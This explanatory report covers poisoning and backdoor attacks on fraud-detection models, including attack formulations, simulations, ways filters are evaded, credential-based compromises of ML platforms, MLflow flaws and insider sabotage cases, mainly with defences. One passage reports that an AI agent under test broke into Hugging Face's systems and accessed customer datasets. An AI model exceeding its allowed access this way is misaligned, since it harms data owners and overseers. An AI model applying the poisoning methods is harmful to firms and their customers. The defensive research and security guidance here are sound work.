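Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* describes an experiment on an online shop's fraud detector in which complex models were more vulnerable to backdoors and simple models were more vulnerable to general degradation. Choosing a simpler model may therefore reduce the risk of backdoors but increase the risk of degradation.

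### Poisoning as a two-level optimisation

Researchers usually write poisoning as one problem inside another. The attacker chooses the poisoned examples that do the most harm, knowing that the defender will then train the best model possible on the combined data:

maximise H(θ*(P)) over all P in A

where θ*(P) is the θ that minimises L(θ; C ∪ P)

The symbols mean:

- C is the clean training data.
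- P is the set of poisoned examples. Each consists of a payment's features, x, and its label, y.
- A contains every set of examples that the attacker could actually produce with his money, accounts and time.
- C ∪ P is the clean and poisoned data together.
- θ stands for everything the model learns. In boosted trees, this means the questions in the trees and the numbers in their leaves.
- L is the training loss, a measure of how badly the model's scores fit the labels.
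- θ*(P) is the model that training produces when the data includes P.
- H is the harm that this model does, as the attacker measures it.

In an untargeted attack, H could be the share of all test payments that the model misjudges. In a targeted attack, it could be the money that gets through in a chosen set of frauds, T:

H(θ) = Σ vₜ × 1[s(xₜ; θ) < 0.9], summed over the payments t in T

Here vₜ is the value of payment t, xₜ is its features and s(xₜ; θ) is its score. The bracketed term is 1 if the score is below the firm's threshold and 0 otherwise.

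Poisoning works because the defender trusts the labels. For a payment labelled legitimate, a common training loss is −ln(1 − score). A fraud mislabelled as legitimate adds about 3.0 to the loss at a score of 0.95, but only about 0.05 at a score of 0.05. Training to reduce the loss therefore lowers the fraud's score, as the attacker intends.

The problem is hard to solve exactly because the attacker would have to retrain the model for every candidate example (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025, *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*). A fraudster also chooses payments, not features. The firm computes the features from an account's whole history, so the ideal x may not correspond to any possible series of payments. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) adds three more difficulties: limited budgets, changing behaviour and late labels. A real attacker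 would probably rely on trial and error.

### A simulated attack on an Italian bank's data

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) simulated such an attacker in what they believe was the first study of poisoning in fraud detection. They used two sets of transfers from an Italian bank. The attacker had data from 2012 and 2013, while the bank's models used 475,767 transfers made between October 2014 and February 2015, about 1% of them fraudulent. The researchers generated most of the frauds artificially because the original data contained few real ones.

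In the simulation, the attacker controls 30 customers' accounts through malware or stolen credentials. He trains a substitute for the bank's model, called the Oracle, on his older data. The attack then runs in a loop:

1. He studies a victim's past transfers and drafts a new one with a plausible time and amount.
2. He scores it with the Oracle. If it looks suspicious, he lowers the amount and tries again.
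3. He sends the transfers that pass. If the bank's model flags one, the bank protects that victim's account and the attacker loses access to it.
4. The bank labels the transfers it did not flag as legitimate and retrains on them. The attacker then tries larger amounts.

Paladini and colleagues varied how much the attacker knew about the bank's system. With no knowledge, he has only some of the victims' past transfers. With partial knowledge, he also knows the model's features and retraining schedule. With full knowledge, he has an exact copy of the bank's model as his Oracle. They also compared a greedy attacker, who raises the amounts quickly, with two who are more cautious.

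The bank used one of six detectors, including boosted trees built with XGBoost. All of them caught more than 90% of ordinary frauds, but at best about one alarm in five was correct. During a two-month attack, the bank retrained its detector every week or every two weeks and gave recent transfers more weight. Paladini and colleagues ran each combination three times and averaged the results.

The table shows how much the greedy attacker stole when the bank retrained every two weeks, with and without a defence the researchers designed.

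| Bank's model | No knowledge | No knowledge, with defence | Full knowledge | Full knowledge, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | €65,107 | €4,330 | €347,093 | €126,509 |
| Random forest plus anomaly detector | €62,549 | €54,517 | €279,612 | €210,141 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | €264,530 | €0 | €468,046 | €146,059 |
| Logistic regression | €238,913 | €36,243 | €871,092 | €360,892 |
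| Neural network | €273,443 | €151,071 | €488,120 | €374,888 |
| Support vector machine | €349,876 | €30,637 | €1,029,231 | €161,967 |

Keeping the features secret gave the bank little protection. Against XGBoost, the greedy attacker stole less with partial knowledge (€190,480) than with none. Weekly retraining made no consistent difference, although it nearly doubled the bank's losses with the neural network when the attacker had full knowledge.

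The attacker needed very little poisoned data. The published rates imply that about 96 fraudulent transfers got past XGBoost in the greedy attack with no knowledge, which is 0.02% of the bank's transfers but equal to about 2% of its frauds.

The defence creates artificial frauds by taking real, legitimate transfers, keeping their amounts and times, and changing details such as the recipient and internet connection. It labels the altered transfers that the model wrongly accepts as fraudulent and retrains the model with them. When XGBoost was trained this way, no attacker who lacked full knowledge stole more than €3,270.

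The artificial frauds also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. At the invented firm, blocking each extra 0.1% of honest customers would stop about 10,000 payments a month, the same as its total number of frauds. The defence was better at stopping an attacker's early attempts than at catching him once the model had learned from his transfers. In one test, losses for the random forest with the anomaly detector were 32% higher with the defence than without it.

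### What the simulation leaves uncertain

The stolen sums do not show how much harm came from poisoning. The attacker would presumably have stolen some of the money through evasion alone, and Paladini and colleagues did not run the attack against a model that the bank never retrained for comparison. Accepted transfers also make the recipient familiar in the victim's history, which can lower the score of the next transfer even if the model stays the same.

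The simulation assumes that customers never report the thefts. The average victim of the greedy attack on XGBoost lost about €8,800, and many people would notice that within two months. Their reports would give the bank correct labels and a reason to freeze the account. The assumption is more realistic for fraud from accounts that the criminals own, because no victim is watching the balance.

The attacker also had the advantage of data from the bank he was attacking. In other respects, the simulation may underestimate the danger. Paladini and colleagues assume that only the bank assigns labels, so their attacker cannot influence them. That assumption is too strong for card payments, where many labels start with a customer's chargeback.

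Despite these weaknesses, the study gives reason to doubt the argument that fraudsters will keep to evasion because poisoning costs more. The poisoned examples here are successful frauds, so each one makes the fraudster money. A fraudster can also poison the model without intending to, or even knowing that it will be retrained.

### Other experiments on fraud models

*Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports a larger effect on an insurance fraud detector. After poisoning, the model's recall fell from 88% to 47% and its accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5%. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, appears to cover the same experiment and describes the poisoning as random label flipping.

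These results need caution because the share of test claims that were fraudulent, which can be calculated from the accuracy, recall and F1-score (which combines precision and recall), differs between the models. It is about 8% for the clean model and about 20% for the poisoned one, but the shares should match if both models were tested on the same claims. The poisoning may have changed the test labels as well as the training labels, in which case part of the fall in performance comes from a faulty test.

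Evidence is also mixed on which models best resist poisoning. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), gradient boosting withstood flipped labels well, while a random forest's accuracy fell almost in proportion to the share of labels flipped, up to about 60%. Paladini and colleagues found the reverse: the random forest lost much less than XGBoost when the attacker had no inside knowledge. The attacks in the two studies were very different, and a fraudster cannot flip anywhere near 60% of a firm's labels. Neither study gives the invented firm a good reason to change its model.

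Some fraud detectors use graphs, which link accounts, devices or people that have dealt with one another. Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, simulated gangs that add new, innocent-looking members to a graph so that their fraudulent members look legitimate. Their attack outperformed earlier ones on five graphs drawn from spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud. This was evasion, because the model was already trained. A payment firm that later trained a model on the same graph would include the false links in its training data, but the experiment did not measure how this would affect the model.

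Gaps in public data limit all this research. Banks rarely share their transactions, and Choi and colleagues' graphs do not include card payments. A typical research dataset gives each transaction one final label. To test the effects of false chargebacks or misled analysts, researchers would need to know who supplied each label, when it arrived and whether anyone later changed it. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* calls for simulators that reproduce late labels and changing behaviour. A simulator could also include dishonest disputes, though its results would depend on the rate of dishonesty its designers assumed.

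### Two hundred wrong labels at the invented firm

Suppose a group finds a new way to commit fraud at the invented firm, and 200 of the group's payments go through without a complaint, so the firm labels them legitimate. These payments make up 0.002% of the firm's 10 million training payments but 2% of its 10,000 frauds.

If the 200 were spread evenly across every type of fraud, the next model would hardly change. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that an attacker can do more damage by choosing which labels to flip than by flipping them at random. A group that repeats one method makes this selection without trying, because its frauds resemble one another.

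Suppose the trees isolate 220 payments that share the group's pattern, 210 of them fraudulent. With correct labels, 95% would count as fraud, so a well-calibrated model would score new payments of this kind at about 0.95 and the firm would block them. If 200 of the fraudulent payments were labelled legitimate, only ten of the 220 would count as fraud. The score would then be about 0.05, and new payments would go through without review.

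The group would need far fewer than 200 wrong labels. With 13, the share labelled fraudulent would be 197 out of 220, or 89.5%, just below the blocking threshold. In practice the trees might not isolate the pattern so neatly, and the penalty in the leaf formula would lower the scores slightly. But a few dozen labels could plausibly determine how a model treats a narrow type of fraud.

The firm's usual test would not reveal the problem. Suppose the group commits another 200 frauds next month and the model catches none of them. If it catches 6,860 of the other 9,800 frauds, its true recall would be 68.6%. But if nobody reports the group's frauds, the firm would count only 9,800 frauds and calculate a recall of 70%.

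### Filtering out suspicious examples

Data sanitisation means removing suspicious examples before training. Many methods look for outliers, on the theory that poisoned examples must differ from clean data to change the model.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, showed how an attacker can defeat filters meant to remove poisoned training data. They tested five filters. One removed examples far from the average of their class, and another measured that distance only along the line between the two class averages. The other three removed examples that a preliminary model fitted badly, that did not match the data's main patterns, or that lay far from their nearest neighbours. Despite these filters, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on a set of film reviews.

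Koh and colleagues beat the nearest-neighbour filter by placing poisoned examples close together, so that each had neighbours. For filters based on averages, they added the filter's rules to the optimisation problem so that they searched only for examples that would pass. They also found that stronger regularisation, which limits extreme values in a model, could make poisoning worse because the model fitted the attacker's few examples less closely.

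Their attacker was unrealistically powerful. He knew the clean data, the test data and the training method, and 3% of the invented firm's data would be 300,000 payments. The models were also linear, unlike boosted trees. Even so, a firm should test a filter against someone who knows how it works.

*Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) reported more success against attacks optimised only for damage, but its filter had difficulty detecting flipped labels, which are closer to the invented firm's problem.

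Later defences have worked well against particular attacks. Gulciftci and Gursoy studied an attack that produces tightly clustered poisoned images, and two of their filters identified every poisoned image without a false alarm. One of these filters flagged examples that were unusually close to their neighbours, the opposite of the nearest-neighbour rule that Koh and colleagues tested. A payment firm that used this filter might wrongly flag thousands of customers who pay the same subscription on the same day.

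Defences still perform poorly against attackers who plan for the filter. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) covers models that predict quantities, such as prices, instead of classes. When the attack was fully stealthy, most of the defences tested left the model with a larger error than using no defence.

Two outlier filters also failed when Paladini and colleagues tried them on their six fraud detectors. When the attacker had no knowledge of the system, the change in the average amount stolen ranged from a 19% fall to a 46% rise. They attribute the differences to which victims the attacker happened to choose. The filters failed because the fraudulent transfers copied the victims' habits and so were not outliers.

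Filtering can also remove useful data. If the invented firm discarded the most unusual 5% of each class, it would lose 500 frauds, perhaps including the first examples of new fraud methods. It would do better to send the filtered cases to an analyst and keep them in the training data unless the analyst finds something wrong.

### Limiting the influence of each account

A firm can cap how many training examples come from one account. If the group made its 200 payments from ten accounts and the firm used at most five payments per account each month, only 50 of the 200 would enter the training data. That is still well above the 13 wrong labels that would be enough in the worked example.

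A group can also open more accounts to get around a cap. In the attack on XGBoost, the 96 successful transfers came from 30 victims, or about three each, so a cap of five would have removed few of them. A cap works better if it applies to the combined total for accounts that share a device, address or recipient, because new identities are easier to obtain than a separate device, address and recipient for each one. The firm would need to exempt large business customers or give their payments less weight, since an honest company may make thousands of payments.

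The firm could apply the same principle to labels by limiting how many disputes from one group of linked customers count against a merchant until someone has investigated. It could also check whether one analyst's decisions account for most of the "legitimate" labels in a suspicious pattern.

### Reviewing labels

Random checks are a poor way to find a small amount of poisoned data. If analysts reviewed 10,000 randomly chosen payments labelled legitimate, they would have only about an 18% chance of finding any of the group's 200 frauds.

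Reviews are more useful where a few labels could change a decision. In the worked example, a sample of 20 from the 220 similar payments would contain about 18 mislabelled frauds. The firm could look for groups of payments that appeared suddenly, involve mostly new accounts or share recipients with confirmed frauds.

Analysts would then need evidence the group does not control. A phone call to an account's owner proves little if the owner is the fraudster. Links to known criminals, false identity documents and money that leaves the receiving account within minutes are harder to explain away. For large or unusual cases, a second analyst should confirm a "legitimate" decision before it becomes a label.

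A small set of carefully checked payments can help the firm assess the rest. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) lists several defences that use trusted data to guide training, and SAGE compares unverified examples with verified ones. Both approaches need trustworthy examples of the fraud the firm wants to detect, which it will not have for a new fraud method until someone investigates it.

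### Testing against protected data and earlier models

The firm should reserve some verified payments only for testing. People and systems that supply training labels should not have permission to change this set. If the set held 2,000 verified frauds, including 40 of the type under attack, missing all 40 would lower overall recall by at most two percentage points, which staff might dismiss as normal variation. If they calculated recall separately for each type of fraud, they would easily see the number caught fall from 38 to none.

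A method called RONI (Reject On Negative Impact) uses a similar idea to remove training examples that make a model less accurate. The invented firm could not retrain its model 10 million times to check every payment, but it could train once without a suspicious group of accounts and see whether recall on the protected frauds improved. Overall accuracy would not be a useful measure because fraud is so rare.

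A firm cannot use a protected set to check whether a model has become worse at detecting a type of fraud that the set does not contain. The firm therefore needs to add verified examples of new frauds regularly, and keep the older ones so that it can compare models over time.

Before each release, the firm should also score the same recent payments with the old model and the new one. Analysts can then examine payments that the old model would have blocked but the new one would approve. This could expose a false history built to weaken an existing defence. It would not expose the group in the worked example, because the old model had never learned to block its method.

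Slow poisoning could also go undetected if the comparison goes back only one month. The firm should keep an older model as a fixed reference, even when it is too outdated for live use. Differences between the old and new models will partly reflect legitimate changes in customers' behaviour, so they should prompt an investigation rather than automatically stop the release. Returning to an earlier model would help only if its training data came from before the poisoning.

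The invented firm should start with a protected test set that has results for each type of fraud, then review sudden clusters among new accounts. Artificial frauds like those in Paladini and colleagues' defence are also worth testing, because they produced the largest measured reduction in losses. The firm should first measure how many more honest customers they would cause it to block.

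## Attacks on the training environment

A fraud group that poisons a model from outside has to commit frauds, hope that nobody reports them and wait for the firm to retrain. Someone with write access to the training environment can skip most of this. By editing the label store, they could make the 13 label changes from the earlier example in seconds, even if analysts had already confirmed those payments as fraud.

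An intruder who lacks an insider's access usually gets it by stealing a password, key or token. Hawkins lists common places to find them: shared drives, internal wikis, staff computers, public code repositories and data leaked in earlier breaches. Phishing also works, and some systems need no login because of a flaw or a careless setting.

### IBM's tests on client companies

Hawkins describes seven scenarios that he and his colleagues on IBM's X-Force Red team have carried out in tests for clients. The tests involved MLflow, an open-source tool for tracking experiments and registering models, and two cloud services for training and running models, Amazon SageMaker and Microsoft's Azure ML.

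| Platform | Starting point | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure ML | Phishing, then control of a data scientist's computer | The data scientist's login | An MLflow password, found in a notebook |
| MLflow | The password from that notebook | An MLflow login | Copies of registered models |
| SageMaker | A repository token found on a shared drive | Permission to change code | Control of a training machine |
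| SageMaker | Amazon keys in a public GitHub account | Full access to SageMaker | Control of a notebook machine |
| SageMaker | Amazon keys in a public GitLab account | Read-only access to SageMaker and storage | Copies of registered models |
| SageMaker | Stolen Amazon keys | Read-only access to SageMaker, write access to storage | A replaced model file, then control of the machine that loaded it |
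| Azure ML | Phishing for a data scientist's access token | The data scientist's permissions | A replaced model file, then control of the machine that loaded it |

All seven scenarios relied on valid credentials, and none required the testers to understand how the models worked. In the sixth, the stolen keys gave read-only access to SageMaker's model registry but write access to the storage behind it, which was enough to replace a model. Hawkins names Amazon's ready-made permission sets, which cover all of a customer's storage, but permission to write to the folder that held the model would presumably have worked too.

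These tests are good evidence that the attacks succeed in real companies once an attacker has a login. Hawkins does not report how many clients the team tested or how many attempts failed, so his results cannot show how common the weaknesses are.

### Notebooks and cloud training accounts

A notebook has the same access as its user's account. At the invented firm, that includes payment histories, fraud labels and training code. Notebooks also save results beside the code, so an old file may still contain customer records. An intruder could copy these records, use the user's permissions to change data, and search for passwords to other systems.

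Hawkins recommends that notebooks fetch passwords from a secret manager, a protected store, instead of containing them in plain text. This would keep the passwords from someone who had only a copy of the notebook file. An intruder who could run code in the notebook might still request them, so the firm should also limit what each password gives access to.

The rented machines that run training jobs often store passwords in environment variables, settings that any program on the machine can read. Hawkins reports that these passwords frequently include logins for the tracking server or the company's main data stores. An intruder on one training machine could use these logins to change the data for every later model.

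In the fourth scenario, the testers attached a startup script to an Amazon SageMaker notebook. SageMaker runs this script as root, the user with full control of the machine, each time the notebook starts. Changing the data scientist's password would not be enough to shut out an intruder who did this, because the script would remain until somebody removed it.

The main evidence would be in CloudTrail, Amazon's log of actions in a customer's account. Hawkins provides a search for any user who, from one internet address, listed the notebooks, created a startup script, updated a notebook, and stopped and restarted it. Few staff do all of this in their normal work, so the search should produce few false alarms. But notebook services do not usually keep a central record of every command, so the firm might have to work out what an intruder did from the logs of the data stores.

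Hawkins argues that firms should protect people who work on model training as carefully as they protect database administrators. He suggests a separate account for training systems, with a second login check such as a code from a phone. He also advises firms to accept notebook connections only from known addresses, limit how long notebook code can run and shut down unused machines automatically. Time limits might interrupt some long training runs but would also cut off an intruder's connection.

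### Code repositories and build pipelines

A build pipeline automatically fetches code from the repository, prepares it and runs it. In the third scenario, the testers altered a project file in the repository, and the client's pipeline ran it with the training job's permissions. This gave them control of a machine that could hold training data and passwords.

A fraudster could use the same route to change the model without touching the stored data. For example, an added line of code could leave out one merchant's frauds each time the job prepared its training set. Analysts who checked the label store would find every label correct. The firm would have to compare the stored data with the data the job used, perhaps by having each job record how many frauds it read for each merchant.

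The repository's history normally shows who changed each line, but Git, the usual software for this, lets people enter any author name. Investigators should instead check which login or token sent the change and from what address. The pipeline's log should record exactly which version of the code each job ran. If a job ran a version that nobody had reviewed, the firm should treat the resulting model as suspect.

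Repository tokens need particular care because automated jobs use them without a person present, and an old token may keep working long after everyone has forgotten it. Hawkins recommends giving them expiry dates. At the invented firm, a one-day token would be enough for the monthly training job, and a thief who found it on a shared drive a week later could not use it.

### Experiment-tracking servers and flaws in MLflow

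An experiment-tracking server stores the settings, results and files from training runs. The invented firm's staff use it to choose which model to release. Someone who could edit the results might make a weak model look like the best candidate. Even read-only access to the server might let someone copy every model.

MLflow's login feature came with a default administrator password in a settings file. Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) warns that a remote attacker could use it to run code as the administrator. A researcher reported the flaw to MLflow's developers in October 2025, and Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys and discloses software flaws, published it in February 2026. The advisory, last updated on 20 October 2026, gives 3.16.1 as the fixed version. OSV's *CVE-2026-2635*, an entry in a public database of software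 flaws, rates the severity at 7.3 out of 10. A firm that had already changed the password is presumably safe from this flaw, even on an older version.

Other flaws let attackers bypass the login. OSV's *CVE-2026-2652* describes how outsiders could submit jobs, read their results, cancel running jobs and add false records on an MLflow server, even with authentication switched on. MLflow used two web frameworks, and the login check in one of them covered only some of the server's addresses. The developers fixed this in version 3.10.0.

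OSV's *PYSEC-2026-419* (2026) covers a similar flaw. If the owner has enabled job execution and approved at least one type of job, anyone who can reach the server can submit jobs of that type without a password. If the job can run system commands or change files, the attacker may be able to take over the server. In spring 2026, Snyk's *Missing Authentication for Critical Function Affecting mlflow package* (2026) listed no fixed version. Version 3.10.0 may fix both flaws because they overlap so much, but a firm that does not need job execution should leave it off.

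According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2657* (2026), MLflow also let any logged-in user read traces and add assessments to them, even for experiments where that user had no permissions. Traces record the steps taken by an application, often one built on a language model. The flaw would matter little to a team that trained only boosted trees, but more if the same server held traces from an assistant that summarised fraud cases for analysts.

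An older flaw, described in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-415* (2026), let an attacker create an account without permission. It has a severity of 9.1, and the developers fixed it in version 2.8.0. Data scientists do not want to lose their past results, so tracking servers can stay in use for years, and some firms may still run versions older than 2.8.0.

These advisories describe possible attacks, not actual break-ins. The danger also depends on who can connect to the server. Keeping MLflow off the public internet blocks casual attackers, but an intruder who controls an employee's computer may already be inside the network.

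The firm needs a log of requests to the server to investigate misuse. Hawkins advises teams to switch on detailed logging when they start MLflow, send the log to a central monitoring system and search it for model listings and downloads. His settings are for gunicorn, a common web server for Python programs, so a team should check that they still work with its version of MLflow. He also suggests searching for the name of his testing tool, but this would catch only a careless attacker. If an attacker used one of the flaws that bypass the login, the log would contain the request and an internet address but no reliable username.

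### Registries and storage buckets

Someone who can write to the model registry can change which version goes live. If an old model missed a fraud group's current method, the group would only need an accomplice with this access to mark that model as approved. The accomplice would not have to alter a model file, so a check of the file would find nothing wrong. The registry's log would record who changed the approval.

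A storage bucket is a cloud folder for large numbers of files. If a bucket holds a model or its training data, an attacker with write access can replace them, and one with read access can steal them. Hawkins warns that a stolen model, such as a fraud detector, can help criminals design inputs that get past it. The simulation by Paladini and colleagues gives a rough measure of this benefit. Against XGBoost, the greedy attacker stole about 77% more with an exact copy of the bank's model than with no knowledge of its system.

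To detect model theft from SageMaker, Hawkins searches for a single user and IP address that, within 24 hours, listed the models, looked up the details of one, checked the bucket's version settings and downloaded a file. To detect a replaced model, he searches for the same actions plus an upload. On Azure, he matches downloads and uploads in the storage log with reads of the model's records.

A data scientist might do all of these things on an ordinary working day, which would cause false alarms. The Amazon searches would miss an intruder who took longer than a day. CloudTrail does not log reads and writes of individual files unless the customer turns this on, so a firm that copied the searches without checking this setting might never receive an alert.

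The invented firm could use a simpler rule alongside Hawkins's searches. Once staff have approved a model, its file should never change, so any later write to it should trigger an alarm. With one release a month, there would be almost no false alarms. To detect theft, the firm could flag any download of the approved file by an account other than the one its release software uses.

Hawkins also advises firms to delete model files they no longer need, which would leave less to steal. The invented firm should still keep the older model it uses for comparison when looking for slow poisoning, and store it where training staff can read it but not change it.

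### Outside packages and base models

A fraud team's code depends on packages that other people wrote, and those packages usually depend on others. Once a training job at the invented firm installed a malicious package, the package could read the labelled payments, change them before training or copy the job's passwords.

Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries describes how attackers compromised a published AI library in 2024. People who installed the library also unknowingly installed software that mined cryptocurrency. Mining uses a lot of computing power, so somebody is likely to notice a slow machine or a high cloud bill. A package that only copied passwords would be much harder to spot. The guidance also warns of typosquatting, in which an attacker publishes a harmful package under a name very close to that of a popular one.

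The risk depends partly on how often a firm installs new versions. Suppose a malicious release stays online for two days. If the invented firm's training job installed the latest version once a month, on a random day, it would have about a 7% chance of getting the malicious one. If the firm's data scientists rebuilt their notebooks from the latest versions every day, they would certainly install it. Installing fixed versions from an internal store avoids this problem, but someone must then watch for security fixes and add them to the store.

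The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends checksums, short fingerprints that change if a file changes. It notes that a checksum verifies a file only against its source, so it cannot detect changes made before publication. If attackers released a harmful package through the real publisher's account, its checksum would match. The agency therefore also recommends scanning software for malware and keeping a list of every component. Logs of package installations would show which machines received a bad version, and network logs might show a training job connecting to an unexpected address.

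Base models also come from outside, usually from a public site such as Hugging Face. In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems through the dataset-processing pipeline. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (hosted applications). *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later finding that the agent had accessed five customer datasets and had affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages.

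### Sabotage by insiders

In October 2024, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training. According to online rumours, he had affected more than 8,000 GPUs (the processors used for training) and caused millions of dollars in losses. TechNode (2024) reported that the company called these claims exaggerated and said its online services and other commercial projects were unaffected. The headline of Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (2024) nevertheless included the figure of $10 million.

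ByteDance sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). 杨's *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒* (2026) reports that the court of first instance treated the case as a breach of contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit his wages. ByteDance has appealed, and the appeal was still undecided in mid-October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

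Tian admitted part of what ByteDance accused him of in a podcast that month. He said he had used GPT to write a program that stopped or froze another intern's jobs about five times over roughly ten days. He said he did it because the other intern had been stopping colleagues' jobs. He apologised to the company but denied poisoning any model.

Former colleagues then published a report that alleges much more. According to 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026), they claim that the sabotage ran from March to July 2024 and affected several projects, and that Tian's folder contained scripts to reverse the training process, imitate hardware faults and disguise when files had changed. 虎嗅网 stresses that this is one side's account and that Tian had not publicly answered it. 凤凰网 checked the backgrounds of three named witnesses and found that two were joint lead authors of one of the affected projects. This suggests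 that the report came from people involved, but it does not prove the allegations.

Both accounts describe an intern who could interfere with a colleague's training jobs, but they disagree about whether he only stopped the jobs or also corrupted them. The difference matters to a fraud team. Staff soon notice a stopped job, but if a corrupted job finishes, they may blame the model's errors on the data or an unlucky choice of settings, and possibly release the model anyway.

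The courts have settled the facts of another case, which IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes as Beijing's first criminal case of damaging an AI model. According to 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), a technology company told one department in summer 2024 to move its files to new servers and said that staff would lose access to the old ones. About four weeks after the last notice, an engineer named Wang logged in to the old servers with his existing password and ordered the deletion of another department's files.

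The deletion ran for 17 hours before maintenance staff noticed and stopped it. By then, the company had lost 89 terabytes of training material and models. Wang said he thought the files were no longer needed, but prosecutors concluded that he wanted space to run an acquaintance's model. He received a prison sentence of five years and ten months, and a higher court dismissed his appeal.

The company had announced that Wang's access was over but had not disabled his login. It was also slow to notice an extremely conspicuous attack, which suggests that many firms would miss a change to a few fraud labels. But neither Chinese case involved a fraud model, and neither insider was trying to help criminals steal money.

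### Why fraud teams are exposed

Fraud teams need real customer data for development because synthetic payments rarely reproduce the habits of honest customers or the methods of new fraudsters. Data scientists may therefore work in their notebooks with the same payment histories that the firm guards closely in its live systems. This gives a thief who wants only customer records a reason to break into the development environment, and the thief may then sell that access to someone more interested in the model.

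Many people and programs can also change what the model learns. Suppose that 40 accounts at the invented firm can alter labels, features, code or model files, and that each has a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a given year. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one compromise that year would be about 18%. With ten accounts, it would be about 5%. The percentages are invented, and a single phishing campaign could catch several people at once, but the calculation shows why it is worth removing unused accounts.

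Retraining then carries an attacker's changes into live service. At the invented firm, a change made the day after a release would not go live for almost a month, which gives staff time to find it. If the firm retrained every night and released the model automatically, the same change could affect live payments by morning, so the firm would need automated checks that worked as fast.

Fraud teams also have insiders who could make money from a weaker model. A group that could profitably spend £30,000 on an operator's stolen login, as in the earlier example, could offer the same sum to a data scientist. The changes would then appear in the firm's logs as authorised work by an authorised person, so investigators would need to know why each change was made. The firm can help by requiring a case number for every change to a confirmed fraud label and keeping the log where data scientists cannot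 edit it.

An insider could also sell information without changing anything. A fraudster who knew which features raised a score, and that the firm blocked payments at 0.9, could plan payments to score just below that level. The logs might show only a data scientist opening files he uses every week. The firm's best chance of detecting the leak might be to watch for an unusual number of confirmed frauds scoring between 0.85 and 0.9.

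## Backdoors and edited models

An insider who can write to the training data, the training code or the saved model can plant a backdoor for a fraud group, so that only payments with the group's trigger get a falsely low score. Outsiders who poison labels can hide one method of fraud, whereas a group with a working backdoor could keep changing methods and add the same trigger each time.

### Backdoors learned from training data

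To teach a model a backdoor, the attacker first picks a trigger, such as a certain amount at a certain type of merchant. He adds the trigger to some training examples and gives them the label he wants, in this case "legitimate". The firm then trains the model as usual. The attack works if the new model, F, meets two conditions:

F(x) ≈ F₀(x) for ordinary payments x

F(T(x)) = t for payments with the trigger

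Here F₀ is the model that clean data would have produced, T is the change that adds the trigger, and t is the attacker's label. Researchers check the first condition with clean accuracy, the share of ordinary examples that the model classifies correctly. They check the second with the attack success rate, the share of examples with the trigger that the model gives the attacker's label. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker changed.

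Planting a backdoor could take very few examples, as the leaf formula for boosted trees shows. Suppose an insider at the invented firm adds 60 frauds with the trigger to the training set, making up 0.0006% of the data, and labels them legitimate. The trees built so far give each one a log-odds of 2.5, or a score of 0.924. If the next tree puts these 60 payments in a leaf of their own, their errors sum to −55.4 and the formula's denominator is about 5.2. With a learning rate of 0.08, the leaf adds −0.85 to the log-odds. The score falls to 0.84, which is already too low for an automatic block, and later trees would lower it further.

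In practice, the tree might not learn the trigger. Training adds one split at a time, choosing the split that most reduces errors at that point. One split can easily isolate a single very unusual value. If the trigger combines three common values, no single split separates the poisoned examples from legitimate payments, so the attacker would probably need many more poisoned examples.

### Why payment triggers are harder to build than image triggers

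An attacker can make a trigger for an image classifier by recolouring a few pixels in a corner. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) explains why triggers are harder to make in tables. Pixels all share the same range of values, but each column in a table has its own, so a value outside that range, such as a device age of 400 years, would look like an error. Columns also have no meaningful order, so the attacker cannot use a pattern that spreads across neighbouring values.

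Categorical fields also cause problems for the attacker. Many models use one-hot encoding, which turns a field such as merchant type into a set of columns, with a 1 in the column for the correct type and a 0 in the rest. A trigger that put a 1 in two of these columns would describe an impossible payment. The attacker also cannot change a merchant type slightly, as they could the brightness of a pixel.

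Feature engineering further limits an insider who plants a backdoor. He can write any numbers into the training table, but his accomplices must later produce the same features with real payments. They can choose the amount and the merchant, though an average over the card's past three months is much harder to control. If the firm rounds amounts to the nearest £10 before training, a trigger hidden in the pence disappears.

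### Experiments on tabular models

Pleiter and colleagues attacked XGBoost and three transformers (a type of neural network) designed for tables, using four public datasets, including one of 589,000 loans. In one version of the attack, the trigger was a single feature set 10% above its normal range. With 3% of the training data poisoned, even the least effective feature gave an attack success rate near 100% in all but one case. The choice of feature mattered more at lower rates, and some features needed at least 20 times as much poisoned data as others.

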